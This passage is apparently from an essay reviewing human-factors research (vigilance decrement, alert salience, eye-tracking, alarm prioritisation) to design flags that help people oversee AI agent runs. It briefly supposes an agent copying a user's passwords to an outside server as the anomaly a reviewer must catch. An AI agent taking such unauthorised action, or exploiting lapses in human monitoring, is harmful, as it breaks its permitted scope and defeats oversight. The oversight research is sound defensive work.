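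P = (1 − φ) Φ[(x − κ)/τ] + φπ

Here x is the strength of the evidence on the screen, κ is the person's cut-off, and τ is the amount of random error in their judgement. Φ is the inverse of z and converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. The person's attention lapses with probability φ, and they then guess, reporting a signal with probability π whatever is on the screen.

Each cause changes the curve differently. A higher cut-off (κ) moves it to the right, so people miss more borderline signals but still report obvious ones. More random error (τ), which means lower sensitivity, makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people then miss even obvious signals. Someone who lapses 10 per cent of the time and never reports anything during a lapse can detect at most 90 per cent of signals, however bright. An ordinary vigilance experiment yields only a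 hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which aren't enough to estimate all four quantities.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared the first and last blocks of a visual task performed by 99 young adults. By the last block, participants had a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, lower sensitivity and more lapses. The evidence for lower sensitivity has since weakened. An online study with Gyles, *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, found the other two changes but could not determine whether sensitivity fell. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.

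*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence against a loss of sensitivity. Its 356 participants judged whether two small marks were unusually far apart, with 40 trials a minute and moving visual noise. McCarley and colleagues chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but the data favoured models without one. People became more reluctant to report signals, had more lapses and were less likely to guess "yes" during a lapse. A reanalysis traced an earlier study's apparent loss of sensitivity to an unsuitable model.

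These results count against depleted resources as a general explanation for the decline, at least if depletion is supposed to make signals harder to distinguish. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance. This is also hard to explain by depletion, because people whose resources had run out should have gained less from trying harder, although motivated people might draw more on whatever remains. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains the decline.

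The distinction affects which remedy to try. A brighter badge could recapture attention after a lapse if the reviewer is still facing the screen, but it won't by itself make a reluctant reviewer more willing to call something an anomaly. Feedback may help with that reluctance. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that, in an 18-minute task, people who received periodic feedback kept up their hit rate and shifted their criterion less than people who didn't. But feedback after every display seems to strengthen the low-prevalence effect, so the timing and content of feedback may matter a great deal.

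### A monitoring task with numbers

Gyles and colleagues used a task somewhat closer to the work of an AI reviewer. They told 180 online participants to imagine being cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, the screen showed four three-digit numbers, each representing activity on a server. The numbers averaged 490 in normal periods and 510 during an attack, but the two ranges overlapped considerably. Participants pressed a key when they thought the numbers showed an attack. Attacks made up 20 per cent of trials, and the task lasted 12 minutes.

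The hit rate fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, too little to distinguish from no change. Over the same period, lapses rose from 5 to 7 per cent of trials, and the chance of guessing "attack" during a lapse fell from 70 to 56 per cent. People also became more accurate at judging the numbers, which partly offset the lapses. Based on these averages, people would have missed an unmistakable attack about 1.5 per cent of the time at the start and 3 per cent at the end.

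Misses doubled in the cases where they are least excusable, but they were very rare to begin with. The experiment also had far more signals than an agent queue would and lasted a tenth as long as Mackworth's session. It shows that detection in symbolic monitoring need not decline within minutes, but it did not test what happens after an hour with one anomaly in a thousand runs.

### Watching a system that is nearly always right

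People who monitor an automated system can stop checking it because it has rarely been wrong, even when they are not tired. Researchers call this complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested it in 1993 with a simulated flight in which people steered and managed fuel while an automated system detected some faults and missed others. People caught fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. This difference did not appear when monitoring was their only task.

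This suggests that people shift their attention from a system that seems predictable to work that needs it more. That is sensible up to a point, since checking takes time and a dependable system needs less of it. The danger is that infrequent checks miss most brief warnings. If a warning stays on the screen for 30 seconds and a reviewer glances at it once every five minutes, the reviewer will see about one warning in ten.

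Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents recreate these conditions. The person overseeing an agent is often also its user and has their own goal, so monitoring is seldom their only task. An agent that rarely needs help gives that person little reason to stay engaged, yet they must step in when it fails. The argument extends what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when something goes wrong.

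The operator loses, among other things, situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is happening. A reviewer might notice a badge at step 41 immediately and still not know why the agent is copying files, which earlier steps led there, or whether the user allowed it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but leave the developer knowing little about what the agent actually did.

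To counter this, Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses at important points, displays that help people regain their understanding, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotation between tasks. Their position paper draws together research on automation and AI, which makes complacency among agent reviewers plausible, but it does not measure that complacency. To test for it directly, researchers would give reviewers agents of different reliability, plant the same anomalies in each agent's work and count how many the reviewers catch. They would also have to vary whether reviewers had other work to do, because the 1993 result depended on that.

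### Reading logs at one's own pace

Reading agent logs differs from watching a clock hand in several ways that could weaken the decrement. The text stays on the screen, the reader sets the pace, and a reader whose attention lapses for a few seconds can go back to the line where the lapse began. Tiredness might instead show up as faster skimming or unopened runs, which an experiment with a fixed pace cannot detect. Network security analysts are a closer comparison. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes them investigating long lists of alerts, most of them false, and calls the work tedious and monotonous. A decline in their performance could therefore come partly from the false alerts rather than from time on task alone.

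Detection usually declines within 20 to 35 minutes, but that range marks when the decline was complete in certain laboratory tasks, so it shouldn't be treated as a safe length for a review shift. In other tasks, detection began to fall within minutes or hardly fell over several hours. An organisation could learn more from its own queue by placing comparable seeded cases at random times in each shift and comparing how many of them reviewers catch early and late. It should also record how long reviewers spend on each run, since a reviewer who speeds up towards the end may be getting more practised or may have stopped reading.

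## Colour, contrast, size and motion

A badge can recapture a reviewer's attention after a lapse only if it stands out from the rest of the screen. People cannot fully process everything in view at once, so they attend to some parts and neglect others. For example, a texting pedestrian can walk into a pole in plain sight (Wolfe and Horowitz, 2017). *Salience, Perceptual Dimensions, and the Diversion of Attention* (2015) defines a singleton as an object that differs widely from all the others on one simple visual dimension, such as a red circle among green ones. People find a salient singleton so quickly that it seems to pop out.

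Feature integration theory explains this by dividing visual search into two stages. People first register simple features such as colour across the whole visual field at once, then attend to one place after another to combine those features into objects. They can detect a lone red circle among green ones at the first stage, so extra green circles should not slow the search. A red circle among red squares and green circles is unique only in its combination of colour and shape, so people have to search for it place by place.

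Pop-out is a matter of degree. In *Locatability and Locatability Robustness of Visual Variables in Single Target Localization*, Wei, Nacenta and colleagues (2026) had 112 people look for one odd object in displays of 12, 48, 192 or 768 objects. Participants pressed a key when they found it, then reported a digit that replaced it, to confirm that they had looked in the right place. The odd object differed in one of seven properties, and larger displays slowed the search for all seven. Going from 12 to 768 objects added 350 milliseconds on average, or less than half a millisecond per extra object, which is too little time for people to have checked objects one by one. A single odd badge should therefore be easy to find in a queue of several hundred runs, at least for a reviewer who is looking for one.

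### Why salience is relative

The contrast of a badge depends on its background as well as its own brightness. One common measure is Weber contrast,

C = (L − L_b) / L_b

where L is the luminance of the badge (the light coming from its surface) and L_b is that of the background. A badge of 95 candelas per square metre has a contrast of 8.5 on a dark grey screen of 10 candelas, but only about 0.06 on a pale page of 90. If reviewers can switch between a dark and a light theme, a badge that is glaring in one may be almost invisible in the other.

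Colour changes are also easier to miss when they appear far from the viewer's task. In *Moticons* (Bartram, Ware and Calvert, 2003), twelve students edited a table of numbers on a wide projected screen that also showed 15 icons. In one part of the first experiment, all the icons were black until one turned red or green for five seconds. The students missed 5.5 per cent of these changes when the icon was near the table and 24 per cent when it was far away.

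In a second experiment, the icons already had various colours and shapes, and the colour signal was a change to a green that no other icon had. People missed this signal far more often than they missed moving icons. When they noticed it, they pointed to the wrong icon in 15 to 20 per cent of cases. The icon returned to its old colour as soon as they reported a change, so they had to remember where it was. A lasting badge would avoid that difficulty, but the experiment also shows that a unique colour can fail to stand out when the other items are colourful too. An amber badge may therefore be hard to notice in an interface that also uses colours for the agent's name, the type of tool and the project.

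### Colour, brightness and size

Wei and colleagues found that people located differences in colour and brightness fastest. Participants found a white bar among black ones and a dark blue bar among pale blue ones about equally fast. A pale red bar among pale blue ones took slightly longer. A large circle among small ones came next, then a tilted bar, a long bar among short ones and a cross among circles. Finding the odd shape took almost twice as long as finding the odd brightness.

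This ranking applies to the objects in the experiment. White and black differ in brightness as much as a screen allows, whereas the red and the blue were both pale. A vivid red badge might do better than the pale red bar, and a light grey badge on a white page would certainly do worse than the white bar. The safest conclusion is that an unusual icon shape attracts attention less well than a strong difference in colour or brightness.

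Size can work nearly as well as colour. The large circle had five times the area of the small ones, or a little over twice the diameter. People found it about as quickly as the odd colour in displays with few objects, but more slowly in crowded, irregular ones. In a regular grid, distance from the centre affected the time to find the large circle less than the time to find the odd colour. A queue of agent runs resembles a grid, so a larger badge is a reasonable alternative to a more vivid one. Wei and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger type was the best way to highlight text. Healey and Sawant point out in *On the Limits of Resolution and Visual Angle in Visualization* that the eye cannot resolve elements that take up too small an angle, so a coloured dot a few pixels wide may fail whatever its colour.

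### Sudden onset

The sudden appearance of a badge can attract attention even if its colour would not. Franconeri and Simons distinguish goal-directed shifts of attention, which people make deliberately, from stimulus-driven shifts, which seem to happen whatever people are doing. One of their examples of a trigger for a stimulus-driven shift is an error message that suddenly appears on a computer screen. Bartram and colleagues describe an experiment in which people browsed a text while information faded in, scrolled past or appeared all at once in a second window. Sudden appearance attracted attention most effectively, and none of the three noticeably impeded browsing.

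However, an alert's onset happens only once, and people can miss it. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, tested this with 30 air traffic control specialists, mostly engineers. Participants steered a simulated aircraft along a route while alerts appeared beside other aircraft on a large screen. One type of alert was orange-red text that appeared and then stayed still, so after the onset only its colour could draw attention. Participants failed to respond to 20 of 240 such alerts, or about 8 per cent, although each stayed on the screen for about 20 seconds. They said afterwards that they noticed this text only when scanning the screen.

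These participants received about two alerts a minute and were told to handle them before the steering task. A reviewer who sees a badge once a week has less reason to scan for it, so the miss rate could well be higher.

### Motion

Motion attracted attention most reliably in these experiments. In the first experiment by Bartram and colleagues, some icons slid smoothly up and down about three times a second instead of changing colour. People missed almost none of these icons, near or far, and noticed them in about one second. Colour changes took 2.3 seconds to notice when near and 4.6 seconds when far away. Halving the distance the icon moved, from two centimetres to one, did not increase misses.

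*Peripheral Popout* (Gutwin, Cockburn and Coveney, 2017) compared several visual properties at five strengths each. Motion stood out even when it was weak and far from the centre of the display, while accuracy for colour and shape fell rapidly with distance. An earlier paper, *Moving Icons as a Human Interrupt* (Ware, Bonner and colleagues, 1992), tested how people typing out a document responded to a small bar that grew and shrank. According to a later summary by Bartram and colleagues, faster movement led to quicker responses but larger movement did not. Even the slowest movement drew acceptably quick responses, and people found it less irritating.

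But not every animation works. Imbert and colleagues compared the still text with four other designs, each of which participants also saw 240 times in total.

| Alert | Missed, out of 240 | Accuracy in the steering task |
|---|---|---|
| Still orange-red text | 20 | Higher |
| Text that blinks once a second | 21 | Higher |
| Text inside four pulsing yellow chevrons | 0 | Higher |
| Circles that close in on the aircraft | 0 | Lower |
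| A darkened screen and a shaking aircraft | 0 | Lower |

Blinking did not make the text easier to notice. Participants also took about three seconds longer to respond to plain text, whether or not it blinked, than to the animated designs. This is worrying because French controllers already used the blinking text for their most critical alerts. Participants missed none of the 240 chevron alerts, but that result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.2 per cent.

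Imbert and colleagues attribute the success of the chevrons to their larger area and jerky movement. But the chevrons were also yellow, which people see better than red in peripheral vision, so the experiment cannot show which property made the difference. It does suggest that designers should not rely on blinking alone to draw attention to a small word.

Combining several visual properties may do little to make an alert more noticeable. In Mairena's 2019 thesis, *Peripheral Notifications*, people looked for targets that appeared for about a quarter of a second across three monitors. Targets that combined colour, shape and motion were only about as noticeable as their most noticeable feature alone. A badge that already moves may therefore be little more noticeable in a brighter colour, although the colour may still help to explain what the badge means.

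### When a brighter alert slows the response

An alert has to attract the eyes, but after that it can interfere with the task. Einhäuser, Neubert and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in four eye-tracking experiments with 19 or 20 people each, reported in *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase*. Participants looked at a small square in the centre of the screen and pressed a button to show whether it had a gap on the left or the right. The next trial began as soon as they released the button. In 12.5 per cent of trials, a second square appeared to one side with a gap at the top or bottom, and they had to respond to it before they could continue. The gap was so small that they had to look straight at the square to see it.

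The alert was a frame around the second square and a tone in the ear on the same side. In some trials of the first experiment, the frame had one of eight Weber contrasts, from 0.1 to 8.5, while the tone stayed at its quietest. In other trials, the tone had one of eight intensities, from 54 to 89 decibels, while the frame stayed at its faintest. Einhäuser and colleagues could divide each response time into the time until the person looked at the square and the time from that look to the button press.

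All 20 participants looked at the square sooner when the frame had higher contrast. Contrast accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in the time to the first look, including differences between people. But once people were looking at the square, they took 10 to 20 milliseconds longer to respond with the brightest frame than with the faintest. This delay is less certain than the earlier first look. It was statistically reliable when Einhäuser and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's results, but not when they compared the eight contrasts directly. In that comparison, contrast accounted for only 0.6 per cent of the variation.

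Brighter alerts did not slow the whole response in this experiment, although the paper's title could suggest that they did. The total time from the alert to the button press fell slightly as contrast rose, but not reliably. It stopped improving at a contrast of about 2.4, where the frame was 3.4 times as bright as the background. Louder tones drew the eyes sooner by about the same amount as brighter frames, but they also sped up the whole response. The difference may arise because a tone could not obscure the visual task.

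In the second experiment, the frame disappeared after a fixed time between 25 and 800 milliseconds. People looked at the square sooner when the frame lasted at least 200 milliseconds than when it lasted 100 or less. Their total response time was shortest when the frame lasted 200 milliseconds and increased as the frame's duration rose to 600, although duration accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. In the third experiment, changing the duration of the tone had no detectable effect.

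The fourth experiment tested this explanation directly. The eye tracker detected when a person's eyes started to move towards the square, so the computer could change the frame's contrast before they arrived. Responses were faster when the frame was bright before the eye movement, and slower when it was bright afterwards. The best visual design was therefore a frame that started bright and dimmed as the eyes moved towards it. A frame that stayed bright was still better than one that was always faint, because starting bright sped up responses more than staying bright slowed them.

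Einhäuser and colleagues offer several explanations for why the frame hurt performance. People might attend to the frame first and need a moment to shift to the square inside it. They also tend to look longer at things that stand out. And a bright frame can make the area inside it look darker, which would make a black square harder to see. If that last explanation is right, a bright border around small dark text is a poor way to mark a suspicious step, and a bright marker beside the text would interfere less.

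For a reviewer of AI agents, however, this delay hardly matters. With ten flags a day, an extra 20 milliseconds per flag adds up to a fifth of a second, while reading a trace takes minutes. Dimming a badge after the reviewer opens the run, without removing it, is sensible mainly because it makes the trace more comfortable to read.

The study's main limit is that participants could hardly overlook the alerts. Each person saw 640 of them, knew they were coming and could not continue without responding. Einhäuser and colleagues measured speed only in trials without errors, so the results do not show whether people would notice a rare flag they were free to ignore. In the first experiment, people began 4.7 per cent of alert trials by pressing a button for the central task, the study's nearest equivalent to a missed alert. These errors were most common when both the frame and the tone were weak,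 so salience may have affected noticing as well as speed.

Einhäuser and colleagues acknowledge that the best contrast could be higher when alerts are rarer. People responded much more slowly to the first alert in each block than to later ones, which suggests that even a short period without alerts can slow responses. But they also cite evidence that sudden onsets capture attention more strongly when they are infrequent. Surprise could therefore make a rare badge easier to notice, while low expectation could make it harder, and this study cannot show which effect is larger.

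### Disturbing the reviewer's other work

A more serious problem arises when an alert interrupts more important work. In the experiment by Imbert and colleagues, participants steered less accurately when the alert darkened the rest of the screen than when it was plain text or chevrons. The closing circles also reduced accuracy compared with the blinking text and the chevrons. Participants complained that the darkened screen forced them to drop a task that might be more important and was hard to resume. The chevrons drew attention just as reliably without this loss of accuracy, because they stayed close to the aircraft they marked and let people choose when to respond.

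Motion disrupts some tasks more than others. Mairena had people play the arcade game Snake while notifications appeared at the sides, and moving notifications reduced their performance. In *Effects of motion in the far peripheral visual field*, 39 adults took a demanding cognitive test with and without movement far to the side, and the movement had no statistically significant effect on cognitive load. A game that requires constant steering may be easier to disrupt than a written test. With only 39 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect.

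Bartram, Ware and Calvert (2001) found in *Moving Icons* that some movements were more distracting and irritating than others. Their later paper describes an editing study in which continuously scrolling text disrupted people's work more than text that scrolled only now and then, but left them no better informed. A badge that pulses for a few seconds and then stays still would keep most of the benefit of motion without becoming a permanent nuisance. It could pulse again if the reviewer has not opened the run after some time.

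Strong signals may also combine badly with strong words. Einhäuser and colleagues describe a driving study in which warnings worked best when a loud sound came with the word "notice" or a quieter one with "danger". Warnings were less effective when both cues were strong or both were weak. This may not apply to badges on a screen, but it is a reason to test a flag's wording and appearance together.

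Imbert and colleagues would reserve the most intrusive designs for extreme emergencies, such as an imminent plane crash. In the folder example, darkening the screen could be justified while the agent is waiting for permission to copy the passwords to an outside server. Once the passwords have been copied, the reviewer still needs to know quickly, but a second or two will rarely matter, so a pulsing badge should be enough.

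### What colours mean to reviewers

Colours have learned meanings as well as making alerts stand out. The American certification rule for alerts on large aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.1322, requires red for warnings, which pilots must respond to immediately, and amber or yellow for cautions, which they must notice immediately but can act on later. The rule also restricts other uses of these colours on the flight deck, which protects their meaning and contrast.

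Other workplaces use different colour codes. On the French radar screens that Imbert and colleagues describe, steady red text marks a lower-level warning and blinking red and white text marks a critical alert. A reviewer who has worked with one system may therefore misread another. An oversight interface should define its colours explicitly and use them in the same way everywhere, especially if agents from several suppliers feed into one queue.

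A colour's learned meaning can conflict with its visibility. People see yellow better than red in their peripheral vision, so reviewers could notice an amber caution sooner than a red warning. Designers can compensate by making the red warning larger or animating it.

Reviewers with red-green colour blindness, which affects about one in twelve men of northern European descent, may find red and amber badges hard to tell apart. The experiments on colour do not show how well coloured badges work for them, because Wei and colleagues recruited only people who reported typical colour vision and none of the participants in the first two *Moticons* experiments was colour-blind. Every colour code therefore needs a second cue, such as a word or a distinct symbol. Shape was the slowest property to find in Wei and colleagues' experiments, so a symbol is better for explaining a badge than for attracting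 attention. A strong difference in brightness can attract attention even if the reviewer cannot distinguish the colours.

### When too many items are urgent

A well-chosen colour becomes less useful if the interface applies it to too many items. Bartram and colleagues note that the recommended maximum is typically eight colours for categories of information. They also warn about systems in which one fault sets off many alarms, because a screen full of flashing items disturbs people without showing them where to look.

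Suppose one of 200 runs contains a real anomaly. If only that run has a red badge, the reviewer can go straight to it. If 40 runs have identical red badges and the anomaly is among them, the reviewer can still ignore the other 160. But a reviewer who opens the red runs in random order will need to open an average of (40 + 1)/2 = 20.5 runs to reach the anomaly.

An interface could instead show the ten most suspicious runs in red and the other thirty in amber. If the anomaly is among the red runs, the reviewer will reach it after 5.5 runs on average. If it is among the amber ones, the average rises to 25.5, because the reviewer opens all ten red runs first. Let q be the probability that the anomaly is among the red runs. The two-colour scheme saves time when

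5.5q + 25.5(1 − q) < 20.5

which is true when q is greater than 25 per cent. Ten runs chosen at random from the forty would contain the anomaly exactly 25 per cent of the time, so grading the badges helps only if the detector's scores are better than chance at ranking the flagged runs. If they are worse than chance, the second colour will delay the reviewer.

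## Placement, clutter and competing tasks

A badge's colour and movement make little difference if the badge appears far from where the reviewer is looking. Eccentricity is the angle between the point where a person is looking and another object. If a reviewer looks straight at a flat screen from a distance D, an object at a distance d from that point has an eccentricity of

θ = arctan(d / D)

People see sharply only within about the central two degrees of vision. For a reviewer sitting 60 centimetres from the screen, a badge 10 centimetres from the line they are reading is about 9 degrees from the centre of gaze, and one on a second monitor, 60 centimetres from that line, is 45 degrees from it. People see less detail further from the centre, and clutter around an object in peripheral vision makes it harder to identify.

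### Where people look

The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed, predicts how people who monitor several displays divide their looking time. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Effort is the work of reaching the information, such as turning the head. Expectancy reflects how often the information in an area changes, and value is how much it matters to the person's goals. A simple version of the model gives each area a score:

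A = sS − fF + xX + vV

The capital letters are an area's ratings for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the small letters are the weights given to those factors. An area's predicted share of looking time is its score divided by the sum of all areas' scores.

Suppose a reviewer's screen has a plain, constantly changing agent trace in the centre and an alert panel in a far corner. The panel hardly ever changes but now contains a bright red flag. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 to 5. Expectancy has a weight of two and the other factors a weight of one.

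| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trace | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Alert panel | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The dull trace gets 70 per cent of the looking time and the panel with the bright flag gets 30 per cent. With a dull flag (a salience of 1), the panel's share would fall to about 13 per cent, so brightness helps but does not overcome the panel's other disadvantages. Moving the panel next to the trace, which reduces the effort to zero, would raise its share to 42 per cent. The reviewer could spend 30 per cent of the time on the panel in many short glances or one long look, so these shares are not the chance of noticing the flag.

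Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, tested part of the model on 61 anaesthesiologists, who wore eye-tracking glasses while they anaesthetised a mannequin. Three experts supplied the ratings for each phase of the procedure and each group of objects, such as the patient or the monitoring equipment. Across 20 combinations of phase and object group, the predicted and observed shares of looking time correlated at 0.78, so the predictions accounted for about 61 per cent of the variation. They fitted junior and senior doctors equally well.

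This is good evidence for expectancy and value, but Grundgeiger and colleagues set the weights for salience and effort to zero. They did this because experts ought to look where information is likely to change and important, whatever its brightness or position. Designers therefore can't use the study to estimate how much a brighter or closer flag would change where people look.

The doctors also missed important events while looking in sensible places. As they inserted a breathing tube, they spent over 90 per cent of the time looking at the patient and less than 1 per cent looking at the monitoring equipment. During this phase the mannequin's heart rate suddenly fell from 74 to 51 beats a minute, and only 13 of the 61 doctors noticed. The questionnaire afterwards asked for the exact heart rate, so it may have missed some doctors who heard the beat slow but didn't know the number. Awareness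 of the patient's condition was also low among twelve doctors who did the task without distractions such as a nurse's phone call, so the main task alone seems to have taken up most of their attention.

### Unexpected events on the flight deck

Pilots in flight simulators have faced events that more closely resemble a rare flag, such as another aircraft on the runway where they are about to land. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) combines 35 studies of how often pilots detect such events. The miss rate depended strongly on whether pilots had reason to expect the event and on where it appeared. It also depended on whether they were flying with a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a path through the air. Because the analysis groups results from different studies, other differences between the simulations may explain part of these effects.

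The analysis then predicts the misses with N-SEEV, an extension of the model (the N stands for noticing). N-SEEV first uses where people normally look to estimate how far an event is likely to be from their gaze. It then combines this distance, called eccentricity, with the event's salience and expectancy to predict whether they notice it. Considering these factors separately helps to identify what is wrong with a flag. A bright badge on a second monitor is salient but far from the reviewer's gaze, and a reviewer who hasn't seen a flag for a month hardly expects one, wherever it appears.

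The three factors can also make each other worse. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) describes work by Steelman, McCarley and Wickens in which some alerts appeared where alerts were rare. People detected fewer of these alerts, especially when the alerts had low salience or high eccentricity. If badges have a fixed column, it should therefore be one that reviewers already check, such as the run status column.

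People can miss an alert even when it appears suddenly in a familiar place. On some airliners, a green box appears around the name of the autopilot's mode when the mode changes, yet pilots sometimes miss it. Nikolic, Orr and Sarter studied why in 2004 and found that a new object is harder to notice when its background has a similar colour or contains other moving elements, as cockpit displays often do. A flag that people notice easily on a plain, still screen may therefore be harder to notice beside a scrolling trace.

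An alert can also mark the affected information itself. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance* (2019) compares a conventional flight display with one that draws a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading to highlight a mode change. The twenty participants moved their eyes differently with the two displays and found the task mentally demanding to different degrees, and the paper concludes that the border improved their awareness. These measures are indirect, and a count of missed mode changes would be stronger evidence.

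### Looking without noticing

People can look straight at something and not notice it. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while focusing on something else. Change blindness is the failure to notice a change. A change usually attracts attention because it causes a brief flicker or movement. If other things move at the same time, or the change happens during a blink, people have to compare what they see with what they remember. A reviewer who is in another browser tab when a badge turns from grey to amber also has to rely on memory to notice the change on returning.

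What people notice depends partly on their attentional set, the features they are looking for. In a 2001 study by Steven Most and colleagues, people followed either the white or the black shapes moving around a screen while an unexpected cross passed across it. Nearly everyone noticed the cross when it matched the shapes they were following, but very few did when it matched the ones they were ignoring. Nearly three in ten people missed a bright red cross, even though it was the only coloured object on the screen and was visible for about five seconds.

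Experts can miss conspicuous objects too. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that twelve of them had looked straight at it.

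These results show that people can miss a conspicuous object, but reviewers may be less likely to miss a badge. Nobody had told the participants that a red cross or a gorilla might appear, whereas reviewers know that badges exist and what they mean. The gorilla is more like an unflagged anomaly of a kind the reviewer has never considered. Attentional set could still cause reviewers to miss amber badges if the interface also uses amber for harmless notes, because reviewers who learn to ignore those notes may start to ignore anything amber.

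People miss some warnings even when they expect them. In *Seeing the Unseen Through Fixation Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis on air traffic control, Li (2026) had 26 postgraduates watch a simulated radar screen for 50 minutes. The participants, none of them working controllers, had to count aircraft and record the type of each warning that appeared in a separate area of the screen. Each person received 189 warnings, which lasted ten seconds each. Li used eye tracking to classify the missed warnings.

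| What happened | Warnings | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The person never looked at the warning | 328 | 62% |
| The person looked at the warning but didn't record it | 109 | 20% |
| The person looked at the warning but recorded the wrong type | 95 | 18% |

If every participant received all 189 warnings, these failures make up about 11 per cent of all warnings shown. Better placement could help most with the warnings people never looked at. The 109 warnings people looked at but didn't record are harder to interpret. Li treats them as cases where people were unaware of what they had seen, but some participants may have understood a warning and been too busy to record it. The warnings also came nearly four times a minute, so they were far from rare.

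### A separate list of changes

A permanent list of changes gives people a second chance to notice something they missed. Smallman and St John developed one for people who monitor aircraft on a radar display. Each row gives the time of a change, the aircraft and a short description, and selecting a row circles the aircraft on the radar. In an experiment where people's only task was to watch for changes, they were faster and missed fewer changes with the list than with instant replays or with markers that appeared with a sound.

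Vallières and colleagues tested the table on people who also had other duties. In their first experiment, 51 students each spent 64 minutes defending a simulated warship. They had to classify aircraft by threat, judge how soon hostile ones would arrive, fire missiles at them, and notice when an aircraft that had seemed harmless became hostile. About half of the students had the table beside the radar. In a second experiment, 39 other students only had to notice when aircraft became hostile, again with or without the table.

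| Measure | Several duties, no table | Several duties, table | Detection only, no table | Detection only, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical changes missed | 13.2% | 14.9% | More | Fewer |
| Mental load, from 1 to 10 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Time spent looking at the table | – | 2.4% | – | 11.5% |

The table clearly reduced misses and mental load when detection was the only task. When people had other duties, it increased mental load without reducing misses, and hostile aircraft hit the ship more often.

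Vallières and colleagues conclude that the table made detection worse for people with several duties, but the evidence is mixed. The difference between 13.2 and 14.9 per cent was too small to distinguish from chance. The table did make people miss more of the changes they had looked at, so it may have left them with less attention for understanding what they saw. The damage to the ship is clearer evidence of harm, and an experiment that measured only detection would not have revealed it.

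One likely reason for the poor result is that the table listed every change. In each four-minute scenario, 25 of the 33 changes were harmless, and nothing in the table distinguished them from the critical ones. Besides workload, the two experiments differed in how the aircraft were classified. In the first, participants had to work out the classification from five pieces of information, while in the second the computer did this and participants could read the result. This easier judgement may account for some of the table's success in the second experiment.

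A reviewer who writes code or answers customers while agents run is more like the students with several duties. Such a reviewer would probably rarely look at a panel that logs every agent action, and looking at it would take time from the other work.

### Ordering and prioritising alerts

A chronological list gives trivial and serious changes the same prominence. The naval simulation produced a change about every seven seconds, so a list with room for ten entries would push each one out of sight in just over a minute. Vallières and colleagues suggest placing the most important changes at the top instead.

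*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared prioritised and unprioritised alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most of the 92 participants were engineering students. One group saw every alarm in white, while the other three saw low, medium and high priorities in yellow, orange and red. The fairest comparison is between the white-alarm group and the one coloured-alarm group that used the same paper instructions, because they differed only in alarm colours. After each of three scenarios, participants rated how well the system helped them tell the alarms' priorities apart. Average ratings were 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2 in the white-alarm group and 4.4, 4.3 and 4.1 in that coloured-alarm group.

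The question made this result almost inevitable, because people are unlikely to praise a system for showing priorities when it doesn't show any. The two groups' ratings of how clear the alarm list was did not differ reliably. Amazu and colleagues also recorded how participants handled the plant, but these results cover only ratings. They therefore don't show whether the colours led anyone to miss fewer alarms or deal with serious ones sooner, or whether changing the order of the list would help.

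Sorting by priority could also make it harder for reviewers to find an alert where they last saw it, because each more serious alert that arrives moves the others down. An interface could limit this by keeping the order fixed while someone is reading the list, with new arrivals marked at the top.

### When people watch the alerts instead of the system

A good list of warnings can draw attention away from what it describes. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Show Me What's Wrong*. Their 21 participants, mostly students, supervised three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to stray from its path. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped completely, unless the participant had already redirected it. In half the conditions, an orange warning also appeared in a list beside the map.

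The warnings helped most with six robots. People reacted about two seconds faster when they had warnings, and the median number of complete stops in a session of two and a half minutes was zero rather than two. With three robots, people reacted about one second faster, but the number of stops did not differ reliably. The position of the warnings may have helped, because they appeared in the list where participants had to select a robot before redirecting it.

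More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back rather than to monitor them. Bahodi and colleagues worry that people who do this lose their overview of the situation, though they relied on interviews and did not track eye movements. The strategy made sense in this task because the warnings covered every fault. It would be riskier for someone reviewing AI agents, because the detector misses some anomalies and a reviewer who reads only the alert list has little chance of finding them.

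Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map so they wouldn't have to look back and forth. Bahodi and colleagues also recommend keeping such information together, but they didn't test a version that did.

### Beside the evidence, in a list or in a dialogue

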